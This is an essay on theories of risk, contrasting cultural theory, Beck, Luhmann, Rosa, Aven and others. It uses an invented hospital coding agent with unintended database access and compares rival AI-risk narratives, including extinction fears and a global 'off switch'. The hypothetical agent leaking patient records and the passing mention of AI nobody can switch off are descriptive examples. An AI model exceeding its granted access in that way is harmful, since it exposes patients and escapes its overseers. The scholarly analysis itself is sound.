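### Cultural theory in surveys and experiments

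If cultural theory is right, people with different worldviews should fear different things. To test this, the psychologist Karl Dake wrote a questionnaire in which people agree or disagree with statements typical of each worldview. In 1990, he and Wildavsky reported that egalitarian Californians were more worried about technology.

Later surveys found much weaker relationships than the theory's supporters had hoped. Brenot, Bonnefous and Marris (1998), in *Testing the Cultural Theory of Risk in France*, gave Dake's questionnaire to a representative sample of 1,022 people and asked them about 20 risks. Worldviews explained at most 6% of the variance in people's ratings of a risk, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.24 (√0.06). If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, someone with an above-average score on the worldview has about a 58% chance of being more worried than average,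 compared with 50% if worldviews made no difference.

Marris, Langford and O'Riordan (1998) surveyed 129 residents of Norwich, in England. Each worldview was associated with concern about different kinds of risk, as the theory predicts, but the correlations were very low. Only 32% of the residents fitted a single way of life on the questionnaire, and the rest fitted several or none. Qualities that people saw in the risks, such as dread, explained much more than worldviews did. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg, a persistent critic of the theory, estimated that worldviews explain about 5–10% of the variance, and complained that the theory's supporters had mistaken statistically significant results for large ones.

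Defenders can reply that Mary Douglas's theory is about how groups and institutions are organised, whereas Dake measured individuals' attitudes. This is fair, but it leaves the original theory with little quantitative support. Taylor-Gooby and Zinn report a different complaint, that the idea of an overarching culture diverts attention from the specific, often local cultures that may better explain people's responses.

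Experiments have produced larger effects. *Cultural Theory and Risk* (Tansey and O'Riordan, 1999) connected the theory with people's views about expertise and scientific integrity, and Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, found that culture strongly influences those views. *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011), which he wrote with Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman, describes an experiment in which 1,500 American adults read about fictitious scientists with excellent credentials. Some read that a scientist considered climate change a serious risk, and others that the same scientist considered the evidence inconclusive. Participants then said whether he was a trustworthy expert.

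When the scientist called the risk high, people with egalitarian and communitarian values were over 60 percentage points more likely to accept him as an expert than people with hierarchical and individualistic values. When he called it low, the second group was more likely to accept him, though his qualifications were the same. In an earlier experiment, Kahan and other colleagues asked more than 1,800 Americans about nanotechnology, which few of them knew much about. Participants' views divided along cultural lines if they had read a short, balanced account of its risks and benefits, but not if they had received no information.

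These results are compatible with the weak correlations in the surveys, because the climate experiment compared people with opposed values on an issue that already divided Americans, while the French survey covered a whole population and 20 risks. But the experiments measured whom people believe about a risk, not the risk description, let alone the risk itself. Kahan treats the effect as an obstacle to recognising what scientists have established, so his argument assumes that some scientific findings don't depend on anyone's worldview.

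### What a calculation leaves out

Even analysts without these biases have to make choices, such as whether to average a risk across a population. In 1985, West Germany's council of environmental experts reported that the population's exposure to lead was "not dangerous on average". Beck (1986), in *On the Logic of Wealth Distribution and Risk Distribution*, the first chapter of the book published in English as *Risk Society*, replied that if two men have two apples and one man eats both, they have still eaten one each on average.

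Suppose that 95 people absorb 4 units of lead each, 5 people absorb 40 units each, and anything above 10 is dangerous. These figures are invented, but they show how the problem arises:

(95 × 4 + 5 × 40) / 100 = 5.8 units on average

The average is safely below 10, but five people have absorbed four times the dangerous amount. The council acknowledged in its next sentence that children near industrial emitters sometimes had dangerous concentrations of lead. Beck also objected to studying one source at a time. If four foods each contain 40% of the dangerous dose of a toxin, each can pass its own test, but someone who eats all four takes in 160% of that dose.

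Jasanoff finds similar choices in American methods. Regulators' classical model of cancer assumes that a single substance causes the disease in a fairly mechanical way. She acknowledges that analysts had improved the model by 1999, for example by representing cancer as a multi-stage process. But routine assessments still rarely captured how several exposures combine. They also gave too little weight to behaviour that makes some groups more vulnerable, such as smoking among asbestos workers.

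Assessors also tend to locate risk in objects, partly because objects are easier to manage than people. After the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman put a piece of rubber seal in ice water to show that it failed in the cold. The official commission, which included Feynman, looked beyond the seal and blamed a management structure that had kept engineers' concerns from the people at the top. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later concluded that no single person or group was necessarily to blame, because the organisation had kept all of them unaware of how complex the decision was. An analyst who lists "seal failure" as the hazard has already judged where in this system the danger lay.

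This argument applies to where analysts draw the boundaries between hazards, as well as to how they describe them. *Beyond the Triplet* (Troxell, Pinkowitz and Paglioni, 2026) gives the example of a chemical store. An analyst can treat it as a possible explosion, a source of polluted groundwater, a cause of chronic exposure or the start of a chain of failures in neighbouring plants. Nothing about the store determines whether the analyst should count one hazard or four. But Troxell and colleagues think the store has the capacity to cause these harms before anyone models it, and classifying a tank that can explode as a groundwater hazard doesn't make it safer.

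Beck's criticism of averages requires the same kind of realism. The average was misleading because some children had much more lead in their bodies than that.

### Those who decide and those who live nearby

Beck's contemporary Niklas Luhmann made the observer part of the definition of risk. In *Risk: A Sociological Theory* (1993), a possible loss is a risk if someone attributes it to a decision, and a danger if they attribute it to an outside cause. Before there were umbrellas, getting wet was a danger. Now it is a risk people take when they leave their umbrella at home, even though the rain is the same.

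The same possible loss can be a risk for one person and a danger for another. The owner of a chemical plant takes a risk by deciding to run it, while the neighbours, who had no say, live with a danger. This difference helps explain why the two sides often argue about different things even when they accept the same probability. It also means that a new safety measure can turn a danger into a risk, because going without it becomes a decision for anyone who could have used it.

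Luhmann concluded that the world in itself contains no risks, since only observers attribute losses to decisions. This follows from his definition of risk, but it doesn't show that hazard and harm also depend on observers. If an industrial plant leaks gas, its neighbours will breathe the same gas whether anyone calls the leak a risk or a danger.

Beck thought that Luhmann had made real threats disappear. On Beck's account, Luhmann held that the economy can respond to pollution only through prices, the law only through guilt and science only through truth. In this view, problems that none of these systems can handle do not exist for them, and protesters who point to such problems are merely a disturbance. Beck mocked the view with the slogan "Silence decontaminates!"

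### The power to call something a risk

In *Risk Society*, Beck (1992) argues that whoever defines a risk has great power. He contrasts workers who lose their jobs, and know it without measuring anything, with people whose tea contains the pesticide DDT. The tea drinkers can't taste it, so they depend on experts to tell them whether it is there, in what dose, and whether that dose is harmful. The experts' answer also affects who counts as a victim, who is responsible and who can claim compensation. Beck wrote that if officials declared DDT dangerous at the levels found in ordinary food, the result would amount to a catastrophe, because DDT was everywhere. Officials therefore have a strong incentive not to admit that they set a limit too high.

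Followers of the French philosopher Michel Foucault go further and treat risk as a technique of government. François Ewald, once Foucault's assistant, wrote in *Insurance and Risk* (1991) that "nothing is a risk in itself; there is no risk in reality". He was describing how insurers group people into a population, calculate how often an accident happens to its members and set a price for covering it. A factory injury once seen as a worker's bad luck or an employer's fault becomes a predictable cost that the whole group shares. Robert Castel described a similar change in psychiatry, from asking whether a particular patient was dangerous to screening populations for statistical risk factors.

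Insurers create premiums and the categories behind them, but they can't create any risk they like, because an insurer whose policyholders have twice as many accidents as its tables predict will lose money.

Jasanoff considers this line of thought in some ways the most challenging criticism of risk analysis, because it concerns who may speak. If officials frame a problem as one of risk, people who can calculate risks become experts, and other people's objections can seem irrelevant or incompetent. The political theorist Langdon Winner argued in the 1980s that the word "risk" can also move the burden of proof. The obvious response to something called a hazard or a danger is to remove it, but if people call it a risk, the obvious response is to study it and compare it with the benefits.

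Studying a risk may take years, during which the source of harm can stay in place, and opponents have to prove that the risk is unacceptable. Troxell and colleagues apply this argument to engineering and add that the word "risk" suggests the people exposed are willing to accept the harm, though they may never have said so. They also warn that risk task forces and "ethics watchdogs" in industries such as AI may create an appearance of caution while the risk continues.

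However, calling something a risk doesn't by itself determine who bears the burden of proof. Medicines regulators constantly talk about risks and benefits, yet the law requires a company to show that a new drug is safe enough before selling it. Winner's argument works best where the law allows an activity to continue until somebody proves it is harmful.

Power over definitions can change how much harm occurs. If officials set the limit for a pesticide too high, people will eat more of it. This is the causal kind of social construction, in which a description changes exposure, but the limit doesn't change what a given dose does to the person who eats it.

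### Asbestos before anyone recognised it

Asbestos is a counterexample to the claim that a danger exists only once people have recognised it. Its fibres cause mesothelioma, a cancer that usually appears decades after people breathe them in. A chart in the European Environment Agency's *Asbestos* shows predicted mesothelioma deaths among British men rising several decades after Britain's asbestos imports rose. Doctors did not generally accept the connection until J. C. Wagner and colleagues described 33 cases from South Africa in 1960. Companies had been mining asbestos there since the 19th century, and it was already killing people before Wagner's paper appeared.

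The objectivists' argument from error applies here too. If a danger exists only when people recognize it, no society can overlook one. This would be especially awkward for Beck, who complained that knowledge of industrial hazards had won acceptance only against "massive denials" from a complacent scientific establishment.

The French sociologist Bruno Latour came close to accepting this consequence. Scientists who examined the mummy of Ramses II in 1976 concluded that he had died of tuberculosis. Latour asked how the pharaoh could have died of a bacillus that Robert Koch discovered in 1882, and compared the claim to saying that machine-gun fire had killed him. He answered, roughly, that scientists extend their discoveries into the past, so from 1976 onwards it was true that Ramses had died of tuberculosis.

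But the miners did have asbestos fibres in their lungs, whereas ancient Egypt had no machine guns. On Latour's answer, we can say that people in 1920 overlooked a danger, because we have since recognised it. His answer makes much less sense of the worry that we are overlooking a danger now, and that worry is a large part of why anyone funds research into new hazards.

Most constructivists don't need to go this far. In *Risk Handling Chain*, Renn calls risks mental constructions but says that the experience of actual harm, such as deaths and collapsed buildings, connects them to reality. Carolan treats statements about risk as statements about what people know, and combines this with a realist philosophy of science. On views like these, the fibres and the cancers were real before people represented them as a risk, and the construction lies in that representation. This answers the asbestos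 objection, but only by granting objectivists that hazard and harm don't depend on description.

It also allows constructivists to explain how a society can overlook a danger. In *Asbestos-Related Disease in South Africa*, Braun and Kisting (2006) describe a largely undocumented epidemic among former workers and residents of mining regions, and they blame particularly exploitative social conditions. Society helped both to cause the disease and to hide it. But Braun and Kisting could call the epidemic "invisible" only because people were ill whether or not anyone recorded it.

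Metzner-Szigeth (2009), in *Contradictory approaches?*, proposes a practical test for constructions of risk that doesn't require comparing them directly with reality. A construction's validity depends partly on how well it brings people's expectations into line with events. A society that expects asbestos workers to stay healthy will be proved wrong, but it can learn from this only if somebody notices. In South Africa, much of the disease went unrecorded, so a false expectation could survive for a long time.

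Beck treated risk as both constructed and real. In one chapter he wrote that "risks are risks in knowledge" and that risks and perceptions of them are "one and the same", but he also referred to "very real and personal hazards" and to dying forests and polluted seas that anyone can see. He later wrote that "there is no ontology of risk". In *Risk Society Revisited*, he explains that within a constructivist framework nobody can declare what really is or is not, and that this "does not square with my experience".

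*Against Beck* (Campbell and Currie, 2006) argues that Beck's attempt to identify risk with the perception of risk fails. The paper is right about the wording in *Risk Society*, which would leave Beck unable to accuse experts of underestimating a risk. His later wording, in *Critical Theory of World Risk Society*, is easier to defend. He says there that risk is the anticipation of a catastrophe, not the catastrophe itself, and anticipation requires someone to anticipate.

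In that sense, a South African miner in 1900 faced no risk of mesothelioma, because nobody anticipated it, but he still faced a hazard that could kill him. Beck can therefore be a constructivist about risk and a realist about hazards without contradicting himself. But when he says that a limit for DDT is too high, he makes a claim about what DDT does to people, and the toxicologist who set the limit can be right or wrong about that too.

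## Positions that combine fact and construction

Beck could be a constructivist about risk and a realist about DDT because he distinguished what the chemical does from what people anticipate. Other researchers also divide the concept of risk, but they disagree about which parts are facts about the world and which depend on the people who assess it.

An invented case makes their positions easier to compare. A hospital uses a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software with little supervision, to maintain its appointment system. The agent's password also opens a database of 200,000 patients' records, but nobody has noticed. An assessor then examines the system and writes: "This coding agent has a 2% chance of causing a serious data breach at this hospital within a year."

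### Sorting the parts of a statement

Hansson thinks that objectivists and constructivists both try to simplify a complex concept by leaving out much of it. In his view, the real challenge is to identify the factual and evaluative components of a statement about risk and understand how they combine. In the hospital example, it also helps to separate out conventions, which are choices that people could have made differently without being mistaken, such as measuring a risk per year rather than per month.

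| Words | Fact | Convention | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This coding agent" | What the software can reach with its password | Whether it is still the same agent after an update | – |
| "has a 2% chance" | The records and tests behind the figure | Which other agents and hospitals to compare it with | How much evidence to demand, given the cost of an error |
| "of causing" | The steps from a command to a leak | Whether the agent is the cause if an employee approved the command | Who deserves the blame |
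| "a serious" | How many records leak and what they contain | The number of records that makes a leak "serious" | How bad a loss of privacy is compared with a loss of money |
| "data breach" | Whether outsiders could open the records | Whether it counts if none of them did | That privacy is worth protecting |
| "at this hospital within a year" | When and where a leak happens | Where the hospital's systems end and when the year starts | Whether later losses matter less |

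Once people have agreed on conventions, many questions become factual. If "serious" means at least 500 records, a leak of 600 is serious and a leak of 400 isn't, whatever the hospital's director thinks. But a convention can also contain a value judgment that is easy to miss. Under this threshold, a leak of the records of all 60 patients at the hospital's HIV clinic wouldn't be serious. Someone could accept that count and still object to the threshold because she thinks it leaves out people who matter.

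Hansson also distinguishes objective components from subjective ones, which is different from distinguishing facts from values. If the 2% is the assessor's degree of belief, it is subjective but not a value, because it isn't a judgment about whether a breach would be bad. A patient's wish to keep her diagnosis private is a value, but whether she has this wish is an objective fact that the assessor could get wrong.

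Hansson rejects a constructivism that treats risk as "independent of physical facts". That view is easy to reject, and most of the constructivists in the previous section don't hold it, since they accept that physical facts constrain what people can sensibly call a risk. Rejecting both extremes therefore leaves most researchers with a position that combines fact and construction, and they still have to decide which part of that combination the word "risk" refers to.

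### Risk as a state of the world

The sociologist Eugene Rosa, whose realism resembles the argument from air-bag injuries, defined risk in *Metatheoretical foundations for post-normal risk* (1998) as a situation or event in which something of human value is at stake and the outcome is uncertain. On this definition, the hospital faced a risk from the moment it gave the agent the password, regardless of when anyone assessed it.

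What people know about the risk is a separate matter. Rosa's framework, Reconstructed Realism, combines realism about what exists with a hierarchy of knowledge, in which some claims about a risk are better than others. Anyone at the hospital can check whether the password opens the database by typing it in. The 2% is much harder to check, and a claim that such agents will gradually make patients less willing to confide in their doctors would be harder still. This partly supports the constructivist view, because social influences can shape a claim more when the evidence for it is poor. For such cases, Rosa drew on "post-normal science", Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz's approach to problems where the facts are uncertain and the stakes are high.

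In *The logical status of risk*, Rosa (2010) insisted that risk is a state of the world, independent of the people who perceive it. But his definition mentions human value, and nothing is at stake unless somebody values it. He can reply that people can value something without perceiving the risk to it. The patients care about their privacy whether or not they have heard of the agent, so the password endangers something they value even if nobody knows it.

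This is a good reply, but it means that Rosa's risks, unlike the mass of the Moon, depend on what people value. They still don't depend on what anyone believes about them, so Rosa is a realist about risk but not a full objectivist.

Uncertainty is a bigger problem for Rosa's view. Merkelsen (2011), in *The Expert-lay Controversy in Risk Research and Management*, reports that Rosa treats uncertainty, too, as a feature of the world rather than of observers. But if the world is deterministic, whether the records will leak next year is uncertain only to people who can't work it out. Rosa would then have to say either that there are no risks or that uncertainty is a feature of observers.

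### Whose uncertainty it is

Terje Aven, a Norwegian risk scientist, and Ortwin Renn chose the second answer. As Merkelsen quotes them, "uncertainty must be someone's uncertainty". They treat the event and its consequences as real, and the uncertainty as something people construct to cope with possible futures. In *On risk defined as an event where the outcome is uncertain* (2009), they defined the risk of an activity as a combination of how uncertain its consequences are and how severe they would be for something people value. In the hospital's case, the activity is running the agent, and the risk includes both the uncertainty about whether there will be a leak and how bad a leak could be for the patients.

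They objected to Rosa's definition mainly because it doesn't fit the way people talk about risk. If a risk is a situation, they argued, nobody can call it high or low or compare two options by their risk. A hospital considering a more restricted password wants to know whether this would lower the risk, and hearing that both options are risky situations doesn't help. They also criticised Renn's own 2005 definition on these grounds.

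Rosa has an answer to this. Aven (2011) acknowledges in *On how to conceptualise and describe risk* that Rosa describes risks by their events, consequences and uncertainties, and uses probability to express the uncertainty. Rosa can therefore call a risk high or low when he describes it, just as a doctor can call an illness mild even though an illness is a condition and not a number.

Rosa's complaint about Aven and Renn's rival definition was more serious. He argued that it contradicted itself by fusing ontology, which concerns what exists, with epistemology, which concerns what people can know. But a concept can combine the two without contradiction. A secret, for example, consists of a fact and some people who don't know it. The concept is coherent, although a world without minds would have no secrets. Rosa is right that risk as Aven and Renn define it can't be independent of minds in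 the way he wants, but this doesn't make their definition incoherent.

The comparison also applies to the months before the assessor arrived, when nobody at the hospital was wondering about a leak. If uncertainty requires someone to wonder, there was no risk yet. If it only requires that people don't know what will happen, there was already a risk, because the staff and patients didn't know whether the records would leak. People can be unaware of a secret without suspecting that there is one. On this second reading, risk depends on minds but not on an assessor.

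Aven and Renn (2010) replied that Rosa had misrepresented their paper. They called his definition one possible way of looking at risk and found its separation of ontology from epistemology attractive, but said the definition led to difficulties that theirs avoided. The three then wrote *On the ontological status of the concept of risk* (2011) together.

### A risk and its description

In a 2011 paper, Aven tries to clarify the dispute by separating a risk from its description. He sorts eleven published definitions into three groups. In some, risk consists of events, consequences and uncertainties. In others, it is a quantity in a model, such as the frequency of accidents in an endless series of similar situations. He treats the rest, such as those based on an analyst's degree of belief, as ways of describing risk, not definitions of it.

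Aven writes A for the events, C for their consequences and U for the uncertainty about both. Risk is then:

Risk = (A, C, U)

If the analyst expresses uncertainty as a degree of belief, P, based on background knowledge, K, the description is:

Risk description = (A, C, U, P, K)

In the hospital example, A could be the agent copying records to a public server, and C could be the number of patients affected and what happens to them. P is the 2%, and K is what the assessor knows and assumes, for instance that the agent will keep its current permissions.

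In Aven's interpretation, an assessor who gives a breach a 2% probability is as uncertain about it as she would be about drawing a red ball at random from an urn in which 2% of the balls are red. He prefers this to the betting interpretation because a bet also reflects a person's attitude to money.

U stays in the description because a probability can leave out some of the uncertainty. In Aven's example, an analyst calculates the probability of deaths on an offshore oil platform by assuming that the structure can withstand a certain load, but it may fail at a lower one. The hospital's assessor makes a similar mistake if she assumes that nobody will extend the agent's permissions and someone does. Her 2% may accurately express her belief and still be a poor guide, so a reader also needs to know how strong the knowledge behind it is.

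If the assessor instead treats probability as a frequency, the 2% estimates the fraction of an endless series of similar hospitals that would have a breach. The description then has to include the uncertainty about that estimate, because within the model there is a true fraction and the estimate may be wrong. Aven thinks it makes no sense to ask how uncertain the 2% is when it is a degree of belief, because it then expresses the assessor's own uncertainty about the breach.

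Aven keeps probabilities out of the definition of risk because people face risks when they drive a car or run a business, even if nobody calculates anything. A definition that requires a model or a degree of belief leaves these risks out. He also thinks risk involves more than uncertainty. The number of people who die on a country's roads changes little from year to year, so there is little uncertainty about next year's total. If risk were just uncertainty, driving in that country would be a small risk even though thousands of people die.

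Aven also excludes the decision-maker's preferences from his definition of risk. Some researchers define risk as expected disutility, which weights each outcome by how much the decision-maker dislikes it. Aven objects that these weights are largely arbitrary and that some decision-makers don't want to state them. The hospital's director may not want to say how many leaked records she would accept to save the cost of one programmer, but the patients still face a risk.

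In a 2025 podcast from the University of Stavanger, where he is a professor, Aven applied this distinction to social construction. He said that calling risk a social construction is uncontroversial if "risk" means the results of an assessment, because analysts make their judgements in a social and cultural context. Scientific procedures can reduce the influence of that context but can't remove it. He read out a passage in which Jasanoff calls risk assessment a social and political exercise, and agreed with it as a claim about assessments. But he denied that the concept of risk also has to be a social construction, since on some definitions risk is objective, or at least "intersubjective", meaning that people share it.

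He was much less sympathetic to Beck's claim that risk and the perception of risk are the same thing, which he said "does not make sense". Perceptions can include how much people like or dislike an outcome, which he thinks a professional description of risk should leave out. But he added that the public sometimes judges a risk better than experts do, because experts may consider only probabilities and historical data, while other people notice uncertainties the data don't cover. An example would be a nurse who distrusts the agent because nobody can tell her what its password gives it access to.

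Aven's distinction between a risk and its assessment lets him accept most of what constructivists have found about assessments. An estimate of 2% is a construction, and a different assessor might have written 5%. But the risk itself isn't fully objective, because it includes uncertainty (U), which by his own account with Renn has to belong to somebody.

### The couple under the boulder

Merkelsen, a Danish researcher, thinks the distinction between a risk and its description fails. He starts from Rosa's example of a couple standing under a boulder that may fall from its ledge. Rosa had argued that "risk" and "danger" are roughly synonyms, since dictionaries define each by the other, and that his definition of risk therefore matches ordinary usage. Merkelsen tested this by putting both words into the same sentences.

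There can be a "risk" or a "danger" that the boulder will hit the couple. But by standing there the couple take a risk, not a danger, and only "risk" can be used as a verb, as in "they risk being hit". The boulder is dangerous but not "risky", whereas a complicated financial product is risky but not usually dangerous. Merkelsen concludes that "danger" is mainly about the thing that threatens, and "risk" is mainly about people who try to control an uncertain situation. This is close to Luhmann's distinction.

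He uses this result against both sides. Rosa wanted his definition to cover risks that people take voluntarily, but these are the cases in which "risk" and "danger" differ in meaning. Rosa therefore can't rely on the two words meaning the same to argue that risks must be as real as dangers.

Merkelsen argues against Aven and Renn that people ignore countless uncertainties, so uncertainty alone doesn't guide anyone's actions. Probabilities do, because they let people act on what they don't know almost as if they had information. He calls this "probabilistic agency" and thinks it is part of what "risk" ordinarily means. If he is right, using probabilities is part of what makes a situation a risk, rather than something analysts do to a risk that already exists, so the concept can't be separated from its application.

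On this view, the patients were in danger before the assessor arrived, but there was no risk until somebody recognised the threat and tried to manage it. Merkelsen holds that the boulder's danger is real independently of any observer, so he isn't a radical constructivist. He compares risks to what the philosopher John Searle calls institutional facts, such as the value of money, which are real only because of how people treat them.

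His linguistic evidence doesn't support a claim this strong. He accepts "There is a risk that the boulder will hit the couple" as good English, and even thinks speakers prefer "risk" to "danger" here. But the couple control nothing in this situation, and the sentence could be true even if they had never noticed the boulder. So at least one ordinary use of "risk" doesn't require anyone to manage anything.

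The other differences may be only grammatical. People say "take a nap" but not "take a sleep", even though a nap is a sleep. Merkelsen also limits his analysis to contemporary English and notes that other languages may draw the distinction differently. It would be strange if the same agent and the same password put patients at risk in one language and only in danger in another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people often use "risk" rather vaguely outside technical contexts, so usage may not be precise enough to settle what risk is.

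Merkelsen has a better argument against treating the event as real, which is that only events that have occurred are facts about the world. Aven and Renn count the breach and its consequences as the real part of the risk, but the breach hasn't happened and may never. Aven and Renn could answer that the real part of the risk is what the agent can do now, rather than a breach next year. The agent can open the database even if it never does, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it.

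Solberg and Njå (2012), in *Reflections on the ontological status of risk*, reach a similar conclusion about risk from a nearly opposite view of possibility. They think possible futures do exist, and that risk is rooted in the transition from many possible futures to one actual present. But they think risk itself doesn't exist, because people may or may not interpret those futures as containing risk. In some of the hospital's possible futures the records leak, and the assessor interprets those futures as a risk. Solberg and Njå infer that all claims about risk are subjective.

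This follows only if "subjective" means that somebody has to do the interpreting. People had to group seven stars together before there was a constellation called the Plough, but someone who says it has nine stars is still wrong. Similarly, if the agent's password didn't open the database and it had no other way in, the claim that the agent could leak the records would be false, however anyone interpreted the situation.

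### Connecting a threat to something valuable

*A relational theory of risk* (Boholm and Corvellec, 2011) explains this interpreting by arguing that a risk has three elements: a "risk object" that someone considers threatening, an "object at risk" that someone values, and a relationship between them. At the hospital, the agent is the risk object and the patients' records are the object at risk. The assessor connects them by working out that the password opens the database.

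The relationship has to be causal. In *The role of valuation practices for risk identification*, Boholm and Corvellec (2015) say that similarity or proximity isn't enough, and that someone has to explain how the one could damage the other. For instance, it would not be enough that the agent and the database run in the same building. But Boholm and Corvellec also treat risk as dependent on observers, because people decide what to value and which features of an object to consider dangerous.

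They support this with a study of how Swedish officials planned a new railway line. Between March 2007 and autumn 2008, Boholm attended all 23 planning meetings for one section south of Trollhättan. At a meeting to identify risks, about 15 officials and consultants wrote risks on sticky notes. For each risk, they noted what it could affect, such as the schedule, the budget, the environment or trust among partners, and had to classify it as red, yellow or green.

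The participants immediately asked whether to include risks that the Rail Administration couldn't influence, such as heavy rain during construction. An official told them to focus on what the planning could influence. Three weeks later, the organisers had compiled the notes into a list of 125 risks.

This is good evidence that an organisation's purposes affect which risks its staff identify, although a study of one project can't show how strong this effect usually is. It isn't evidence that those purposes affect what can go wrong, since heavy rain can flood a building site whether or not anyone has listed it as a risk. The relational theory also has to accept that causal connections can exist before anyone notices them, as the one between asbestos and mesothelioma did. Otherwise it couldn't explain how people overlook a risk.

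The theory is most useful for explaining disagreements. In *Risk entanglement and the social relationality of risk*, von Scheve and Lange (2023) examine cases in which people share a risk object but have different objects at risk. A patient may worry about her diagnosis, the finance director about a fine, and the agent's supplier about its reputation. All three can accept the 2% and still disagree about how bad the risk is. If the hospital buys insurance against fines, it reduces the finance director's possible loss without protecting any patient.

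*Risk, Danger, and Trust* suggests refining the theory to treat some threatening relationships as dangers and not risks, as Merkelsen also argued. It also suggests that people who see a relationship of risk will exclude the threatening object only if they distrust it. The hospital could therefore agree that the agent threatens its records but keep using it.

### Hazard, probability, risk and governance

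Troxell and colleagues propose a more systematic division into four layers. The lowest is the hazard, which they consider real before anyone models it. At the hospital, the hazard is software that can reach the records. The second layer is probability, which represents uncertainty about the harm. The third is risk, which they define as uncertain harm that people have organised for a decision. The last is governance, in which institutions use the assessment to justify what they do.

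On this account, the 2% is a probability but not yet a risk. It doesn't determine which consequences matter, whose losses to include or how long a period to consider, and an analyst has to decide these things before she can calculate even an expected loss. Troxell and colleagues therefore deny that risk is a mind-independent feature of the world, but they think the hazard, the rules of probability and the evidence all constrain the analyst's result.

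They think politics is most visible in the upper layers, such as when the hospital's board decides that 2% is acceptable and the patients live with the consequences. But analysts don't complete the layers in order. An institution's purposes can also influence which hazards its analysts model, as happened with the rain in Sweden.

Troxell and colleagues want assessments to cover four things that scenarios, probabilities and consequences can leave out. The first is who bears the harm and who benefits. The hospital may save a programmer's salary while the patients bear most of the possible harm. The second is when the harm occurs, since someone could still lose a job over a leaked diagnosis ten years later. The third is whether the people exposed agreed to the risk and have a say in it. Fourth, assessors should admit when there may be kinds of harm that nobody can list yet.

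This account answers the asbestos objection, since the hazard existed before anyone recognised it. But it leaves the boundary between hazard and probability unclear, because it doesn't settle whether a hazard has a strength. Troxell and colleagues call a hazard a "causal propensity", and on the single-case version of the propensity reading, a propensity has a strength. If the agent's tendency to cause a breach this year has a strength, the 2% figure can be right or wrong, and part of the probability belongs to the lowest layer. If it has no strength, a claim that one agent is more likely than another to cause a breach is only about what people know.

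Troxell and colleagues also seem to disagree with Aven, but much of the difference is about what the word "risk" refers to. Aven uses it for what exists before the description, and Troxell and colleagues use it for what people produce when they prepare a decision. They make evaluation part of risk, whereas he leaves preferences out. Aven objects to including a decision-maker's trade-offs between outcomes, but he doesn't deny that analysts select consequences because people value something, and his definition with Renn includes this.

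### What would exist without an assessor

Ylönen and Aven (2023), in *A framework for understanding risk based on the concepts of ontology and epistemology*, classify positions by their claims about what exists and how people can know about it. A simpler way to compare the positions is to imagine that no assessor comes to the hospital and nobody else examines the agent, but the staff and patients are still there and still value privacy.

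| Position | What would exist anyway | What an assessor would add |
|---|---|---|
| Rosa | The risk, because something of value is at stake and the outcome is uncertain | Knowledge of the risk, which may be good or poor |
| Aven and Renn | A possible breach with real consequences, and a risk if people's ignorance of the outcome counts as uncertainty | Judgements about how uncertain and severe the consequences are |
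| Aven | The risk (A, C, U) | The description, including the 2% and the knowledge behind it |
| Merkelsen | The danger | The risk, once the assessor recognises the threat and tries to manage it |
| Solberg and Njå | Possible futures, including some with a breach | The interpretation of those futures as a risk |
| Hansson | The physical facts that the statement refers to, and the patients' values | A statement that combines these facts with value judgements |
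| Boholm and Corvellec | The agent, the records and the access that connects them | The relationship of risk between them |
| Troxell and colleagues | The hazard | A probability, and then a risk organised for a decision |

### A disagreement about the world or about a word

In every row of the table, the agent could leak the records before an assessor noticed the problem. The positions differ on whether to call this a risk, which looks like a disagreement about a word. Merkelsen separates the dispute about ordinary usage, which evidence can help settle, from the dispute about what exists, which he thinks no evidence can settle.

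One way to tell these disputes apart is to stop using the word "risk" and see what people still disagree about. They can all accept that the password opens the database, that a leak would matter because people value privacy, and that assessors decide how many records make a leak serious. Rosa can call the unnoticed situation a risk and Merkelsen can call it a danger while both expect the same things to happen at the hospital. Aven and Renn nearly concede this when they describe Rosa's definition as one possible way of looking at risk.

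But they would still disagree about the 2%. Suppose two assessors have the same evidence, and one says 2% while the other says 4%. Rosa's view that uncertainty is a feature of the world suggests that something in the world could make one of them closer to the truth. On Aven's degree-of-belief reading, nothing does, although one of the assessors may have used the evidence badly. This disagreement is substantive, and it is the same problem as whether tonight's flight has a probability of its own. Dividing risk into facts and constructions doesn't solve it, because the two sides disagree about which part the probability belongs to.

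The choice of words can still have practical effects. Suppose the hospital's contract requires the agent's supplier to disclose every "risk", and the supplier never checked what the password opens. Under Rosa's definition, the supplier failed to disclose a risk. Under Merkelsen's, it could argue that there was only a danger, because nobody had recognised the threat. A supplier that avoided looking for threats would then have fewer risks to disclose. The hospital can prevent this without settling what risk is, by requiring the supplier to check everything the agent can reach and to disclose any way the agent could expose patients' records.

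## Deciding what counts as an AI hazard

A hospital can require its supplier to disclose every way an agent could expose patients' records, but the supplier still has to decide where to look. Anyone listing the hazards of AI in general has to make that decision for a wider range of harms, which could include a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, software that treats applicants unfairly, an agent that breaks into other people's computers, or a future system that nobody can switch off. If hazards exist before anyone lists them, a list can be incomplete or wrong, but if people choose what counts as a hazard, two groups can write different lists without either making a mistake.

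### Three groups, three lists

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared three groups with rival accounts of AI risk. They borrowed Jasanoff's idea of a "sociotechnical imaginary", which is a shared vision of the future that institutions support and that people expect science and technology to bring about. They chose one text to represent each group:

- *The Problem* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), for people who fear that AI will cause human extinction.
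- *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), by the investor Marc Andreessen, for "accelerationists", who want AI to develop as fast as possible.
- *DAIR Research Philosophy* (2022), by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), for critical scholars who study present harms such as surveillance and racial bias.

They used discourse analysis, a close reading of how a text presents the world. They asked the same questions of each text on four dimensions.

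| Dimension | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision of the future | Superintelligent AI destroys humanity unless governments stop or strictly control its development | Growth brings abundance, and the threat is stagnation | Technology serves marginalised communities, who may also refuse it |
| Social order and values | Safety and survival, which AI developers don't take seriously enough | Markets and ambition, which regulators obstruct | Care and shared control, in place of existing hierarchies |
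| Role of science and technology | Great progress or destruction, with AI eventually replacing human researchers | A solution to every material problem | A political activity that is never neutral |
| Human agency | A narrow chance to create a global "off switch" | Entrepreneurs, if governments leave them alone | Communities, if they organise against existing power |

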